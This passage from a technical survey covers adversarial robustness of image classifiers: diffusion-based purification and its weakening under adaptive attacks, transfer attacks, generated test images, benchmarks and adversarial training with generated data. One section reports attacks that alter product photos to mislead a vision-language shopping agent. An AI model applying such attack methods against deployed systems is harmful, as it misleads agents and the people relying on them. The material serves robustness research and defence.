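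Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this result, which concerns whole distributions, doesn't guarantee that any one image keeps its class. A second theorem limits how far the cleaned image can be from the original. The limit is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when there is no cleaning. This theorem describes the harm that noise can do, so the evidence that DiffPure removes attacks has to come from experiments.

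DiffPure's results in those experiments looked very good. With t* at a tenth of the full noise schedule, a mid-sized network with DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design had 65.24% without extra training data. With a larger network, DiffPure reached 71.29% under the same limit and 80.60% under an L2 limit of 0.5. When the task was to detect glasses in photographs of faces, accuracy under attack was 90.63% with DiffPure. It was 10.80% when the defense instead searched for the closest image from StyleGAN2, much as Defense-GAN would, perhaps because a generator flexible enough to copy almost any picture can also copy the attack.

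### Why DiffPure's scores fell

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier: gradients that vanish or explode, the memory needed to compute them, and randomness. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to retrace the denoising path instead of storing every step. The method gives the right gradient only if its numerical errors are small.

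Chen and colleagues found this method inadequate. They computed exact gradients, averaged them over ten random draws and took 200 larger attack steps, which lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy under the L∞ limit from 71.29% to 44.53%. DiffPure had been roughly level with the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, but this result put it 26 points behind.

Under the L2 limit, the figure fell only from 80.60% to 75.59%. These two results used different noise levels, 0.075 and 0.125, and Chen and colleagues measured 72.65% at a level of 0.1. A smaller fall is plausible, since an L2 limit of 0.5 allows less than a third of the total change that 8/255 per pixel does. DiffPure's protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack also looks weaker. Under the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, Nie and colleagues had reported 55.0%, while Chen and colleagues measured 12.89%, though with a different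 network.

Chen and colleagues observed that enough of the adversarial change survived the cleaning to fool the ordinary classifier that followed, even though the attacks did not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class. They therefore attributed most of the failure to that classifier, which was Schott and colleagues' second objection.

Randomness had also made DiffPure look stronger than it was. Nie and colleagues tested a version that removes the noise along a fixed path, which scored 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version. They took the gap as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. Better attacks have since lowered the random version's score to almost the same level, so most of the gap probably came from attacks that handled randomness badly.

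Du and colleagues repeated the evaluation in 2026 with exact gradients, averaged over 20 draws. They measured accuracy with one cleaned copy of each attacked image and with the average prediction over 50 such copies. The energy-based purifier in the last row takes 1,500 small random steps towards images that are more plausible under its model.

| Purifier and test | First reported | Exact gradients, 1 copy | Exact gradients, 50 copies |
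|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 70.64% | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.58% | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 40.93% | 24% | 22% |
| Energy-based, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 54.90% | 8.43% | 6.08% |

The last row isn't an exact comparison, because Du and colleagues had to retrain the energy-based model with smoother units. The retrained model still scored 49.80% under approximate gradients, so retraining explains little of the fall. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images.

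Averaging over copies makes the classifier's usual result on an image more consistent, whether that result is right or wrong. This improves accuracy against the weaker L2 attack and slightly reduces it against the L∞ attack. Accuracy measured with single copies is also noisy, ranging from 48% to 58% in three runs on the same 60 images.

Randomness can also make a defense look weaker than it is. *DiffAttack* reported cutting DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues re-ran the attack and averaged over 50 copies, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn that an evaluation exaggerates an attack if it counts a success as soon as one random copy fools the classifier.

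Testing has improved unevenly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still relies on approximate gradients and tries to compensate with up to 200 attack steps. Extra steps help little if the gradient points the wrong way, and Du and colleagues' approximate-gradient attack on DiffPure failed even with 100 steps.

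### Later purifiers

Nguyen and colleagues' own purifier, NADD, uses more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image as it removes the noise. The correction steers the result into a ring around the input, far enough away to remove the attack but close enough to keep the content. On ImageNet, NADD had a robust accuracy of 44.23% under an L∞ limit of 4/255, about 2 points above the previous best. It takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure, and needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, which makes exact gradients practical to compute. But the 44.23% was measured with AutoAttack, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on the model's estimates. DiffPure's history is a reason to be cautious about that kind of benefit.

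*Keep It Real* compared two kinds of compression model used as purifiers: those that stay close to the original pixels and those that generate realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree. Under adaptive attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, making one model's output more realistic raised accuracy from 16.30% to 34.50%. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 5.19%. However, the attacks mostly used ten steps, while Chen and colleagues used 200 against DiffPure.

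An attacker may not need access to the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial images against one public diffusion purifier and tested them on others based on blurring, compression or diffusion. With changes limited to 4/255, the images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Every pipeline ended with the same classifier, so its weakness may partly explain this result. It can't fully explain it, because attacks made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion ones.

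### Purifying what an AI agent sees

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers on an AI agent that reads web pages as images. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a named product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions that most strongly activate the agent's vision network. The table gives the accuracy lost on unaltered pages, in percentage points, and the accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

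| Defence | Accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same, with more noise elsewhere | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise only | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

Diffusion clearly helps in a way that compression and plain noise do not. However, the figures for an informed attacker are upper limits, and the attack averaged its gradient over only two random draws per step. The 57.5% was measured on 60 pages, so the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

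Purifiers built for small photographs can badly damage other inputs. Many shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was trained on. When the agent answered questions about text in unaltered photographs, shrinking them lowered its accuracy by 35.7 points, while cleaning them in full-size tiles lowered it by 4.0. Speed was less of an obstacle, because four denoising steps protected the shop pages about as well as 200 and took 1.05 seconds per pass instead of 45.57.

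Trying to detect where the attack was or how strong it was did not help on these pages. Divide-and-Conquer adds extra noise to selected regions, and removing that extra noise made no clear difference. SSNI, a purifier that estimates the right noise level for each image, kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed noise level with the same accuracy on unaltered pages kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the attacker altered a photo with smooth, gradual changes in brightness, because the estimator treated those changes as ordinary content.

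## Generating inputs to find a classifier's errors

A developer can also use a generator to test a classifier before anyone relies on it. The developer generates images of a known class, runs the classifier on them and collects the ones it gets wrong, perhaps to retrain it on them later. The generator only has to produce some valid images that cause errors, whereas classification by synthesis requires it to be able to reproduce every image in the class.

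Attacks with a small limit on pixel changes start from a real image, and the limit keeps the label correct because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. But it also confines the search to close copies of images the tester already has. A stop sign in a different font or size differs by far more than the limit allows. A generator can produce such a sign, but its output isn't guaranteed to still show a stop sign.

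### Searching for an error while keeping the label

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN whose generator g takes a latent vector z and a class y. Training also produces an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the class of real and generated images. To find an image of class y that the tested classifier f mistakes for class t, a program looks for the z that minimizes

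$$-\log f(t\mid g(z,y))\;-\;\lambda\,\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$$

The term with f is small when f gives the wrong label a high probability. The term with c is small when c gives the intended class a high probability, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is 1 and both probabilities are 0.90 for one image, the loss is 0.21. If a second image gets 0.99 from f but only 0.20 from c, its loss is 1.62, so the search favours the first image. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps z close to a random starting point, because otherwise the search might find the same image every time.

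The auxiliary classifier can also be wrong. If c classifies a badly drawn 7 as a 1 and f correctly classifies it as a 7, the search records an error that f didn't make. Song and colleagues therefore had five people label or reject each image and used the majority vote. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

The search was tested on two MNIST classifiers with proofs that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could fool the first on no more than 35.0% of digits and the second on no more than 5.8%. The search generated 10,000 digits that fooled each classifier, and people agreed with the intended label on 86.6% of them for the first and 88.8% for the second. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, people agreed with the intended label on 85.2% of the generated digits, while the best published attack with a pixel limit succeeded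 on 10.4% of digits.

The proofs still hold, because they cover only small changes to real digits. The classifier had already misclassified every image in the count, so 88.8% is the share of those images that people accepted, not how often the classifier fails on a random generated digit. For 1s, people accepted only 48.3% and 57.3%, so roughly half of the apparent errors on 1s were badly drawn digits.

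Many of the errors were also specific to one network. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the valid images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network. The same network without adversarial training got 95.1% of the images right, and the two classifiers with proofs got 77.1% and 84.3%.

### Describing errors in words

A latent vector doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, searched over text prompts instead:

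1. A text-to-image model generates many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", to measure the classifier's usual failure rate.
2. A captioning model describes the images that the classifier got wrong.
3. The text-to-image model generates new images from each caption, and the program keeps captions that raise the failure rate.
4. The program shortens those captions to find the phrase responsible.

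This needs only the classifier's answers, not its gradients. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet made three particular mistakes.

| Class | Mistaken for | Added phrase | Plain prompt | With phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | bee | on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | chainlink fence | in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | snow leopard | green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

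The classifier is about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee when the fly is on a flower, but it still does so in only about one in 140 images. Without an added detail like the flower, errors are so rare that finding 20 cats mistaken for snow leopards took 9.1 million images. Two vision transformers mistook flies on flowers for bees far less often, in 0.023% and 0.0027% of images.

Failure rates on generated images don't carry over to real photographs. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of the flies generated from the plain prompt but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set, perhaps because the generator tends to produce clear, typical pictures. It can also produce rare variants too often. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 real ones.

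Comparing two prompts avoids only some of these problems. Bees on flowers are a common subject for photographs, so a generator asked for a fly on a flower might sometimes draw a bee, and the classifier would then be right to call it one. Wiles and colleagues also tried DALL·E 2, and the number of images classified as bees rose from none to nine out of 30. This doesn't rule out that explanation, since the second generator probably learned from similar pictures.

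Real photographs are a better check. Wiles and colleagues found 30 photographs for each query with Google Image Search. Adding the flower to the query raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to two, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish classified as fences from zero to four. They then tried 36 more pairs of classes, with 100 photographs per prompt and five ResNet-50s. In six pairs, the models made the mistake on real photographs, and made it more often with the added phrase. For example, they misclassified robins as hummingbirds 1.1% of the time in general and 10.3% of the time when the robins were in flight.

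In the other 30 pairs, the mistake never occurred on real photographs with either prompt. Wiles and colleagues suggest that they had too few photographs, but this can't explain every case. For example, the ResNet-50 mistook white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs in 41.7% of generated images. If the rate on real photographs were even 5%, the chance of seeing no such mistake in 100 photographs would be 0.6%. Either the generated boas looked more like dogs than real ones do, or the search engine returned a different kind of picture.

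### When the generator is wrong

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, 80 of which don't show the class in the prompt, and the classifier disagrees with the prompt on 100. If those 100 include all 80 mislabelled images, the classifier made only 20 errors on the 920 valid ones, a rate of 2.2%. The generator caused the other 80% of the apparent errors.

The classifier may also agree with a wrong label. If the prompt asks for a dog sled and the image shows dogs and snow but no sled, a classifier that relies on context may still answer "dog sled". Let a be the apparent error rate, w the share of wrong labels and d the share of mislabelled images on which the classifier disagrees with the prompt. Its error rate on valid images is

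$$e=\frac{a-wd}{1-w}$$

With a = 10% and w = 8%, this gives a true error rate of 2.2% when d is 1, 6.5% when d is 0.5 and 10.9% when d is 0. So a tester who knows only how many labels are wrong can't work out the true error rate.

Wrong labels can even make a worse classifier rank above a better one. If 8% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would disagree with all of them and have an apparent error rate of 8%. A classifier that fails on 3% of valid images but agrees with half of the wrong labels, because the background fits them, would have an apparent error rate of 6.8%.

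How often generators get the class wrong depends on the prompt. Wiles and colleagues put the error rate at 1.45% for unambiguous prompts, which is small for most purposes but three times the ResNet-50's failure rate on generated flies. Generators make more errors on more complicated prompts. *MetaLogic* (2025) gave Flux.dev and DALL·E 3 pairs of differently worded but logically equivalent prompts, and the images often failed to match, commonly because an object was missing or appeared twice.

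Searching for failures raises the share of images with wrong labels, in the example from 8% of all the images to 80% of the apparent errors. If one person checks the 100 apparent errors and judges each correctly 95% of the time, they will accept 19 of the 20 real errors and 4 of the 80 mislabeled images, so 17% of the accepted images will still have wrong labels. A majority of five such people would misjudge only about 0.1% of images if their mistakes were independent, but people tend to disagree with the label on the same ambiguous pictures.

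*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out stricter rules for human checks. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must already get it right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image alone or by getting the classifier to give a second valid label. The label people most often give the altered image must match the original's, and they must rate the image as hardly more modified than real images. Fazlija and colleagues screened participants for colour blindness, because many of these attacks change colours.

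A study asked 346 participants to rate images from six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. None of the attacks produced images that people rated as close enough to unmodified. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six, so a model could do some of the screening before people are involved.

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to avoid images that look artificial, but a tester can use them because their correct labels can still be obvious. However, the classifier may then fail because of the artificial look rather than the change the tester wanted to study.

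### Control images

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on edited photographs. Its program writes a caption for a real photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the image style. The program discards changes that are too close to the class name. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping the rest as it was. In one example, replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers made a ResNet-50 fail to recognise the sled.

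As a control, Prabhu and colleagues passed the same photographs through the diffusion model without changing the caption. If the process itself caused the errors, accuracy would fall on these reconstructions too. The table gives accuracy on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. The last column is an estimate of how much wrong labels could contribute to the drop.

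| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Edited | Drop (points) | Possible effect of wrong labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% | 8.0 | 2.8 |

The reconstructions had almost no effect, so the edits caused the drop. But this control can't show whether the edits preserved the label. One failed edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in an image whose class was "space bar". When 15 people looked at a sample of 50 edited images, they found the original label still plausible for 95%.

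The remaining 5% matters because the drops are small. If a classifier would have got those images right at its usual rate, but now counts as wrong on all of them, it loses 5% of its original accuracy. That would account for about a third of CLIP's drop and all of ConvNeXt's. The real effect may be smaller, since a classifier can still give the old label from context. The 5% is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 50 images. Prabhu and colleagues have good evidence that CLIP is sensitive to these edits, but only weak evidence that ConvNeXt is.

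### Benchmarks made of failures

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a fixed, public test set from generated images that classifiers got wrong. They used Stable Diffusion to generate objects from 113 classes against 468 backgrounds, with 47 textures and in 32 materials. Unusual combinations alone weren't difficult. A large version of CLIP classified 94–96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only images that four models all got wrong, and had people remove the invalid ones, leaving 4,835.

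This selection accounts for most of the low scores on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also selected real ImageNet photographs that the same kind of models misclassified, and these were even harder to classify.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs selected for failures | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

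Some of the difference may come from wrong labels in ImageNet, since the same selection would make them more common. CLIP's 21.9% accuracy shows that models tend to fail on the same images, which is useful to know if a developer plans to use one model to check another. It doesn't mean that CLIP fails on four out of five objects in unusual settings.

The scores for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images, aren't comparable with CLIP's because these models had to choose between two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ranked highest. Guessing would score 50%, and LLaVA did no better. LLaVA-NeXT, the newest model in the comparison, scored 64.8%, below the 72.0% of its predecessor LLaVA-1.5. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the benchmark's published results don't show how well current models would do.

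The human check also leaves some doubt about the labels. Workers could accept an image if they recognised the object or if it could serve the same purpose as the named object. A classifier isn't clearly wrong if it gives a different name to an object accepted for its purpose. The workers' agreement was 91.09%, and the disputed images matter more for a model with a 28% error rate than for one with a 78% error rate.

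In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured how much an image can change before a classifier gets it wrong. For each class and each of 14 changes in weather or style, they trained a small set of adjustments to Stable Diffusion's weights. They controlled the strength of each change by multiplying the adjustments by a number s. Raising s can take an image from light snow to snow that buries the object, while the object's shape stays much the same. A classifier's failure point on an image is the smallest s at which it gets the image wrong. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can have very different failure points, and a developer of self-driving cars might prefer the one that keeps working until the snow is heavy.

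Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength. Networks that had learned from images without labels were generally more robust than those trained on a larger labelled dataset.

Strong changes can remove the object, so a filter discards images that no longer seem to show their class. It uses CLIP to compare each image with text descriptions, and both CLIP and DINOv2 to compare it with the unchanged image. The filter discards an image if at least two of its four tests flag it. The table uses the measured performance of this filter, and of an older one that uses only CLIP's text comparison, to estimate how each would do on a pool in which 8% of labels are wrong.

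| Filter | Bad images removed | Good images removed | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| CLIP text only | 90% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Dünkel and colleagues | 88% | 12% | 1.2% |

Both filters remove most of the mislabelled images, but the older one also removes a third of the good images. The good images it removes tend to be the hard ones, so classifiers look more robust than they are. With the new filter, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell about as steeply as on images that people had checked. The new filter could still favour classifiers that work like CLIP or DINOv2, because it keeps the images in which those two networks recognise the class.

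Generated images also differ from ImageNet photographs even without added snow. A ResNet-50 classified 68% of plain Stable Diffusion images correctly. Dünkel and colleagues raised this to 74% by fitting Stable Diffusion's text input for each class to ImageNet's photographs, and they used the resulting images as the baseline for measuring every change.

### Average errors and worst cases

Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the limit, whereas probabilistic robustness measures how often the classifier is right when the change is random:

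$$\text{PR}(x)=P_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Probabilistic robustness and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 picture lies at an L2 distance of 0.1, beyond a flat boundary. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 will reach it easily. A random change of length 0.5 spreads over 3,072 dimensions, so it typically moves the picture only 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, towards the boundary. It would have to move the picture 11 times as far in that direction to cross, which practically never happens. If every picture were like this, probabilistic robustness would be almost 100% and robust accuracy would be zero.

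Unlike a failed attack, random testing gives a statistical bound on the error rate. If 10,000 independent random changes cause no error, the true error rate for such changes is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to the distribution of changes that the tester chose, and uniform pixel noise resembles few of the changes that occur in camera images.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained with different methods on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and also improved robust accuracy. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and widened the gap between training and test performance. The specialised methods kept more of that accuracy but protected less against attacks, so a developer who expects only random disturbances might still choose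 one of them.

A generator lets us apply both measures to changes more meaningful than pixel noise. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, measured accuracy on generated images, on images after random changes to their latent vectors, and on images after the worst changes a search could find. The random changes must keep the latent vector plausible. For example, if z and n are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then √(1 − s²)·z + s·n follows the same distribution for any s between 0 and 1, so even a large change gives a plausible vector.

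In three case studies with five classifiers each, resistance to the worst latent changes correlated with ordinary accuracy but not with resistance to pixel attacks. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for natural shifts. However, hardening classifiers against pixel attacks made the smallest latent change that caused an error more visible in the image.

An average error rate can also set a limit on the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, assumed that a generator with normally distributed latent vectors produces all the images. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a share α of the images in each class, and moving a latent vector by a distance r never changes the image by more than the attacker's limit. Errors can't stay hidden in a small corner of the latent space, because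 any region that holds a share α of a normal distribution has many other points near it. At least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+r\big)$$

of the latent vectors lie inside the region or within r of it, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With α = 5% and r = 1, this comes to 26%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 74%. With α = 1%, the limit is 91%.

The inequality rules out high robust accuracy when the average error rate is high, but doesn't ensure it when the rate is low. In experiments with generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet, even the most robust classifiers fell far short of the theoretical limit. Their average error rates therefore don't explain why attacks succeed against them so often.

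## Training classifiers on generated inputs

Developers can also add generated inputs to a classifier's training set. Examples of the known classes can help the classifier resist attacks, and examples that belong to none of them can train it to make low-confidence predictions on such inputs.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after an attacker has made the most harmful change that the limit allows:

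$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and S is the set of allowed changes, such as changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. In practice, the program runs about ten steps of PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

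If the program solved the inner problem exactly and the loss came out close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network on its training images. PGD can't guarantee this, because it might miss a better attack. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they concluded that an attacker using only gradients was unlikely to do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

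Most recent work uses a variant called TRADES. Its loss has one term for accuracy on unaltered images and another, multiplied by a number β, for how much an attack changes the network's output. A larger β usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

### Overfitting to attacks

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that long adversarial training harms a network's robust accuracy on test images, although long ordinary training rarely harms test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 56.8% partway through training but finished at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The loss on attacked training images fell throughout, so the networks were learning to resist attacks on those particular images.

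Keeping the best checkpoint was enough to make the original 2017 method perform as well as TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights and altering the training images in several ways, but none alone did much better than stopping early.

A shortage of data is the most common explanation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves that the shortage can be severe in a simple model where each class is a cloud of normally distributed points. For example, an input might have 3,072 values, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier takes n training examples, flips the signs of those from the second class, and uses their average as its weights. The table gives its approximate accuracy on new inputs, both unaltered and with every value moved by up to 0.5.

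| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one example, most of each weight is noise. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because their own noise is unrelated to the weights and largely averages out. But an attacker can shift each input value in the direction that does harm given its weight, so the noise in all the weights adds to the damage. Training on more examples reduces this noise. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) states more generally that, for this model, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of input values.

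Photographs don't form two such clouds, and researchers still disagree about what causes the overfitting in real networks. But the model implies that more data should help, which is easy to test.

### Replacing real data with generated data

Extra real data raised one large network's score on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% with the standard 50,000 training images to 65.87%. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection whose owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive material. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from a generator trained only on the original 50,000 images.

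They first trained a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier, f₀. The diffusion model produced new images and f₀ labelled them. They then trained the robust classifier on a mixture:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_0(x)\big)\Big]$$

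The number α sets the share of real images. Training with 100 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 66.10%, slightly more than extra real photographs did.

This is surprising, since the generator's only information about the ten classes comes from those 50,000 images. It adds assumptions about how to fill the gaps between them. Even crude assumptions help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted one normal distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images, which raised a smaller network's robust accuracy by 0.93 points when used in training.

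The extra images have to differ from the training images while still resembling real ones. To measure this, Gowal and colleagues looked up each new image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other new images. Blending pairs of training images, a standard way of enlarging a dataset, produced images whose nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For the diffusion model's images, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often. StyleGAN2, a GAN, scored better on the usual measure of image quality, but its images were slightly closer to the training set and helped less (58.17%, against 60.73% for the diffusion model's).

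The labels do not have to be perfect. Even when f₀ was only 74.47% accurate, a large network trained on its labels reached 59.83%, above the previous record without extra data.

### Fifty million images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training method but used a newer diffusion model, EDM. EDM generates images of a requested class, so they need no separate labeller. The table shows how the number of generated images affected one CIFAR-10 network, with the amount of training held fixed. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

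| Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The overfitting had practically disappeared by half a million images, which fits the explanation that the networks had been trained on too little data. Ordinary accuracy also rose.

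The gain from 1 million to 50 million images is small partly because the training time was fixed. Training used 35,000 generated images in each of 400 passes, or 14 million in total, so most of the 50 million went unused. In a separate test with 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. A larger network trained for 2,000 passes with 50 million images reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% accuracy on unaltered images.

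Improving image quality raised robust accuracy most when the images were poor. Researchers usually measure quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images in a network's features. Lower scores are better. Robust accuracy was 57.78% with images at an FID of 35.5, 62.81% at 2.5 and 63.35% at 1.8. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found a similar effect among images from a single generator. It sorted six million images into ten groups by how easily a network could tell them from real ones, and the most realistic group gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the least realistic.

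The gains are smaller when the generator has little training data. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues got 23.40% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, compared with 21.56% without generated images. A generator trained on the full ImageNet collection gave 31.30% with the same number of training passes. Much of the larger gain probably came from the additional real photographs used to train the second generator.

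### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E remains however large the network and dataset become. B and E depend on the FID of the generated images, so better images make additional data more useful and lower E.

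According to the formula, a developer with high-quality images should increase the number of weights (N) and the amount of data (D) at about the same rate, and the 2023 record holder had too many weights for its data. The researchers checked this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59%, almost a point more than the record holder. Their largest run used 300 million different generated images and scored 73.71% on altered images and 93.68% on unaltered ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, scored 71.7% on altered images.

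The formula predicts robust accuracy of about 90% with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the record run used a little over 10²¹. A forecast across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a separate reason to expect a ceiling on robust accuracy.

The researchers showed three people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64% of these correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Some of the attacked images no longer showed any recognizable object, while others clearly showed the wrong one, such as a horse that now looked like a different animal. The researchers judged 727 of the images shown to be invalid. With those removed,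 the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The close match between 90% and 90.46% is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of these images before any attack, so part of the shortfall comes from small, unclear photographs. The attacks targeted the network, not the people, so the result doesn't measure human robustness. The argument for some ceiling below 100% is stronger than for any particular figure. If the limit on changes to an image lets an attacker turn a horse into what people would call a deer, a classifier that agrees with people will be marked wrong.

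The ceiling is well above current results. *VanillaBench* lists 75.28% as the highest CIFAR-10 score, for a method called MeanSparse that adds an operation to an already trained network. That score may be revised down, as MeanSparse's CIFAR-100 score was. MeanSparse appeared to raise a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 44.78%, but RobustBench now lists 42.25%, slightly below the unmodified network, after an attack that approximated the operation's gradient. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, and their 73.71% is the safer figure to quote.

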